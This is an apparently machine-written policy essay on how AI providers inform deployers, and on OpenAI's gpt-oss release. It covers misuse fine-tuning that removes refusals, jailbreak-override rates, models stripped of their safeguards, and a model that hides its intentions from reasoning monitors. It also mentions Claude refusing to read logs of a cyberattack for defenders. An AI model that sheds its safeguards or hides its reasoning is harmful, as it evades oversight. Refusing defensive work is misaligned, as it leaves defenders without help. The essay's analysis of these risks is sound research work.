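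A usage policy mainly sets out what customers are allowed to do. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for example, forbids customers to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review. The firm's use of the chatbot would comply with that rule if managers made the decisions, but the policy gives the firm no way to judge whether the managers' review is any good.

Developer documentation contains more practical advice, but customers may not find it. For example, Anthropic's advice on standing instructions for conversations about self-harm was deep in the system card for Claude Fable 5. Guidance so important to safety belongs on the page where developers learn to connect to the model.

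The third kind is a legal duty. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, reports that obligations for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 53(1)(b) requires these providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. The Act's minimum list, in Annex XII, covers the usage policy and the technical facts in the table above. It has no separate entry for test results or known failures, so a provider could complete the list and still say little about where its model fails.

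The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these requirements into a standard documentation form, which marks which entries are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for downstream providers. Companies that sign this part of the Code also agree to answer reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The software firm may find this commitment more useful than the form, because it can ask whether the laboratory has seen the model mark down people who write imperfect English. It would also be useful to learn that the laboratory has not tested for this.

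The firm can also negotiate with the supplier of its model. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. But a small software firm has little bargaining power against a large laboratory. The AI Office may publish standard contract terms, though they would be voluntary.

None of this reaches the retailer directly, because the laboratory's duty is to inform the firm that builds on the model. If that firm leaves a warning out of its own instructions, the retailer may never see it, and a longer supply chain has more points where a warning can be lost. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) distinguishes companies that provide a model from those that train it further, those that build it into a product and those that use the product. The hiring firm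 could both train the model further and build it into a product. CERRE, a European research organisation, warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

### Whether deployers follow guidance, and who is to blame

Rite Aid's records are unusually good evidence of how a deployer treats its instructions, because they show what employees did after thousands of alerts. But they come from one company, and the FTC acted against it because its deployment had gone badly.

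Beyond that case, almost all the evidence is practitioners' impressions. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser who prepares organisations for the AI Act reports repeatedly meeting deployers who regard compliance as "the vendor's job". Advisers mostly meet organisations that need advice, so this does not show how common the attitude is. Providers could learn more by logging how their own products are used, as the hiring firm does when it records whether managers open conversations.

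Critics argue that guidance mainly shifts blame from a system's builder to its user. Rite Aid's contract with its first supplier supports this view, since the supplier sold a product for identifying people but refused any responsibility for misidentifying them. The FTC brought its complaint only against Rite Aid and did not name the suppliers. Yet Rite Aid had told a supplier about the inadequate photographs and the dozens of false alerts. Under the AI Act, a provider has to collect such reports and correct its product where necessary, so a disclaimer would not have ended the provider's responsibility.

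The suppliers also have a reasonable defence, which is that they could not supervise employees in every shop to make sure they compared two photographs. If the law held providers responsible for everything their customers did, providers would have to inspect those customers or refuse to sell to the smaller ones. The maker of a general-purpose model with millions of users could not do either.

The fairest approach is to assign each fault to whoever could have found and fixed it. The suppliers could have tested accuracy, and the first supplier could have added a way to record mistakes. Rite Aid was responsible for the photographs, the training, the size of the watchlist and the decision to carry on after thousands of false matches. A warning should move responsibility to the deployer only if the deployer can act on it, and "Discretion is advised" gave a shop assistant nothing to act on. The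 same test applies to usage policies. If a laboratory can see that a customer is breaking its rule on hiring but keeps selling to that customer, the rule protects the laboratory more than it protects job applicants.

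## gpt-oss, a model whose maker cannot monitor its use

A lab can cut off a customer who breaks its usage policy only if the model runs on servers it controls. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, or parameters. The larger model fits on one high-end graphics chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

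OpenAI receives no logs from these copies. It can't suspend them the way Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, and it can't stop people from retraining them to answer requests they would normally refuse. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not add protections or revoke access after release. OpenAI therefore had to look for dangers before release and put its advice to deployers in writing.

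### Training the model for misuse

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a determined attacker will not use an open model as released. Makers of earlier open models usually estimated the danger from the released version, by measuring how often it refused harmful requests. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, instead took the attacker's role. They trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, and it soon refused almost nothing while staying about as capable as before. They also trained copies to be as good as possible at hacking and at biology relevant to weapons. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

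OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This excludes a government with its own AI laboratory, which would not need gpt-oss. The assumption is demanding, and sensible for a worst case.

OpenAI tested whether such an attacker could raise the model to the level the company calls "High". In biology, this means giving novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI compared the model trained for misuse with its closed model o3, which it had placed below that level, and with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

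**Biology.** The misuse-trained model beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how but scored lower than o3 on the other three internal tests. It answered written questions well but was poor at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, scoring below human experts even after extra training on that skill.

The misuse-trained version of gpt-oss generally did better than other open models. On a new test built from unpublished procedures, even the ordinary gpt-oss was clearly ahead of them. SecureBio, which later tested GPT-6 Astra, found the misuse-trained version three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model. On most tests, though, at least one other open model came close to the ordinary gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the danger without significantly advancing what open models could do.

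The comparison was probably harsher on gpt-oss than on its rivals, because the researchers trained only gpt-oss for misuse. But the timing happened to help gpt-oss, because OpenAI began with DeepSeek's model as its main comparison and the other two came out during testing. If OpenAI had finished earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance over existing models.

**Hacking.** On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the misuse-trained model scored three points below o3. The extra training barely helped, partly because the ordinary model had not refused any of the hacking tests. Without hints, no model could complete an attack on a simulated network. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too soon.

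Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if given 367 tries at each. A criminal attacking a live network would risk discovery long before making that many attempts, but someone searching a private copy of open-source software for flaws could let the model keep trying.

These results may understate the worst case. The researchers had fairly little training data, gave the model simple tools and did not try to restore the biology data that OpenAI had removed from its original training. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut.

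### What the outside experts asked for

OpenAI showed a draft of the study and unpublished details of its methods to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. For example, it made its hypothetical attacker stronger by adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures, and it added a test whose questions were not already online.

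It declined three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | It had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA, a test on published laboratory procedures, to judge the danger, because it reflects real work imperfectly | The test gave information that no other test did |
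| Estimate how far an open model could fill in where a closed one refuses | Closed models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of these tests, so the result would reveal little |

Keeping ProtocolQA was convenient for OpenAI, since gpt-oss did badly on it and OpenAI treated it as a required part of the assessment. Dropping it probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion, because the model also fell short of experts on the newer test. The third reason is sound, but it also reveals that tests made of harmless questions cannot measure what an attacker would gain by switching to an open model whenever a closed one refuses.

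OpenAI did not explain why it did not adopt eight less urgent recommendations. Still, it published how many recommendations outsiders made and how many it adopted, and it gave no such count for the firms that tried to jailbreak Astra.

### What deployers have to add

OpenAI calls the document a model card rather than a system card because other organisations will build the systems. It warns that in some contexts these organisations will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products, and leaves them to work out when. If the firm with the hiring chatbot replaced its rented model with gpt-oss on its own servers, the work would shift as follows.

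| Task | Rented model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Block harmful requests | The laboratory's classifiers and the firm's filters | The model's own refusals and the firm's filters |
| Notice misuse spread over many conversations | The laboratory or the firm | The firm |
| Keep and protect logs | Both, under their contract | The firm |
| Respond to a new jailbreak | The laboratory can update its safeguards for every customer | The firm must find out about it and fix its own copy |
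| Withdraw the model | The laboratory | The firm can switch off its copy, but nobody can recall the rest |

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss is worse than o4-mini at obeying the deployer's standing instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, gpt-oss-120b resisted such attempts 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. So a firm's instruction to "never change a score because an applicant asks" would be weak protection by itself. OpenAI suggests that developers can train the models further to resist attacks they encounter, but a small firm may not have anyone who can do this.

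OpenAI also chose not to train the models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, because a model trained this way might learn to hide its intentions. The reasoning is therefore more useful for monitoring, but it may contain invented facts or offensive language. Developers should filter or summarise it before showing it to users. The hiring firm could keep it in a restricted log and never show it to applicants.

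Without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions on a hard factual test, and gpt-oss-20b to 91%. A firm that runs either model offline for privacy can't use web searches to reduce such errors.

The firm may not get much more information under EU law. The AI Act exempts providers of models released under free and open-source licences from having to inform companies that build on those models, unless the models pose systemic risk.

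### The guidance that came with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released the weights on Hugging Face early the next month (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Most of the launch post is about performance (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), but one section is unusually frank about the model's hacking ability.

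Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. So the cuts removed only a small part of the new ability, much as OpenAI's cuts to biology data made little difference. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore with further training.

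Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and agents, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) presents open weights mainly as a way for customers to control their AI, and compares Ergo's scores, speed and cost with those of other models. Amazon's download page includes code for loading and running the model. Amazon wrote its own licence, which KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German trade article, calls generous but not open source. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also set commercial limits. According to the blog Interconnected, companies could use the model internally for free but needed a deal to sell it as a service.

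OpenAI's card is more useful to the hiring firm than either launch post because it reports how often users can override a deployer's instructions. A government or security team deciding how worried to be about the release would find Moonshot's exploit scores more useful.

### How open models respond to requests for misuse

In September 2026, in the Scale AI test of cyber misuse mentioned earlier, Oathout and colleagues sent six models human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attack ability and 20 ways of persuading a model to help. Another language model judged each answer, counting it as a violation if it was geared towards attack and specific enough to act on. The worst of the six models had a violation rate of 44%, far above that of any closed frontier model.

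Scale sells this kind of testing to AI laboratories, businesses and governments, so it benefits when readers worry about misuse. The gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the test is narrow. Each prompt was a single message, whereas serious attackers use models as agents that write and run code. The test also measured how readily a model complies more than what it can do, and the 44% figure comes from only one open model.

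gpt-oss is a useful counterexample. In OpenAI's own tests with known jailbreaks, both versions resisted about as well as o4-mini, so a maker can give an open model good refusals. It can't make them permanent. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July with labels meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Many are probably variants of the same few models, and the count does not show how many people use them for crime, but it does show that removing safeguards has become routine.

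Testing before release does not help much if nobody acts on the results. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that British and American government testers found in July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking. Moonshot still released the weights that month.

### The case for releasing the weights

Anyone can now study gpt-oss for as long as they like, retrain it and examine its internal workings, whereas Apollo Research had three days with Astra. Open release gives every researcher the access that Charnock and colleagues want companies to grant to selected evaluators, and researchers can publish their findings without a company lawyer's approval.

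Running a model privately also helps people with legitimate reasons for secrecy. A hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to a supplier, and it decides what to log and when to delete the logs. A court order for OpenAI to keep records, like the one in 2025, would not cover the hospital's records, though a court could still order the hospital to keep them. Open models can also help defenders against cyberattacks, as when Claude refused to read the logs of the July attack on Hugging Face and Hugging Face could use an open model instead.

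These benefits shrink as models grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 20 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, so few hospitals could run it. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that even Ergo may be hard to run at first on hardware other than Amazon's. Most organisations will probably rent such models from hosting companies, which can keep logs, add filters and cut off abusers. A maker that requires hosts to sign a contract, as Moonshot did with K3, could make safeguards a condition of that contract.

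### The case against

A criminal can run a private copy of gpt-oss without an account. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 spying campaign because the attackers used its servers and left records there. If they had run an open model on their own machines, only they would have had those records, and no provider could have banned them or warned the victims.

Outside scrutiny is limited for the same reason. If a researcher finds a dangerous ability in gpt-oss next year, OpenAI can release a safer version, but people who want the dangerous ability will keep the original.

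The danger also depends on how good open models are. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz told a conference in November that they were "getting almost as good as frontier models". Kurtz runs the security company CrowdStrike, so he has a commercial interest in the threat. His claim is true of some coding tests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one such test and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. But on a test of scientific work at the command line, Amazon measured 35.7% for Kimi and 67.9% for Astra.

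On balance, releasing gpt-oss was reasonable. OpenAI had tested the model thoroughly for severe misuse and found that it stayed below the limit the company had set. The release also gave researchers and private users something they could not get from a hosted service. The same benefits would not justify releasing a model that had exceeded the limit.

### Whether the 2025 comparison still holds

OpenAI made three judgements about gpt-oss, and they have aged differently.

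| Judgement in August 2025 | Compared with | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Even after misuse training, it falls short of High in biology | Human experts and o3 | Probably still true, though attackers have better tools |
| Even after misuse training, it falls short of High in hacking | o3 | Less certain, because better agent software could make up for some of its weaknesses |
| Releasing it would not significantly advance open models' abilities in biology | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | Still true of gpt-oss, but no guide to newer models |

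The models in the last row are now far behind. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that, at launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This does not mean Kimi can hack as well as Astra, and Moonshot says it remains behind the best closed models at hacking. But the general picture from 2025, when every model OpenAI tested was well below High in hacking, no longer holds.

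Wallace and colleagues warned that comparing each release only with its rivals could let open models reach a dangerous level in small steps, even though no single release made much difference. They therefore advised makers to consider the absolute danger as well.

Moonshot's release fits that warning. The company cut the hacking data so that K3.1 Pro would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's test, the highest score by an open model had been 85.7%, by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The released version of K3.1 Pro stayed below that score, and the uncut version would have exceeded it. By that standard the release was responsible. Yet in three months the score of Moonshot's own open models had risen from 33.3% to 81%, and anyone who downloaded K3.1 Pro can keep it.

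Comparing a model with its rivals is still useful, as it is in the draft scale for jailbreaks, but the comparison should supplement a fixed limit, and a copy of the model trained for misuse should be tested against that limit. Such a limit would have allowed the release of gpt-oss in 2025, but it would rule out releasing the weights of a model like Astra, however capable other open models had become.
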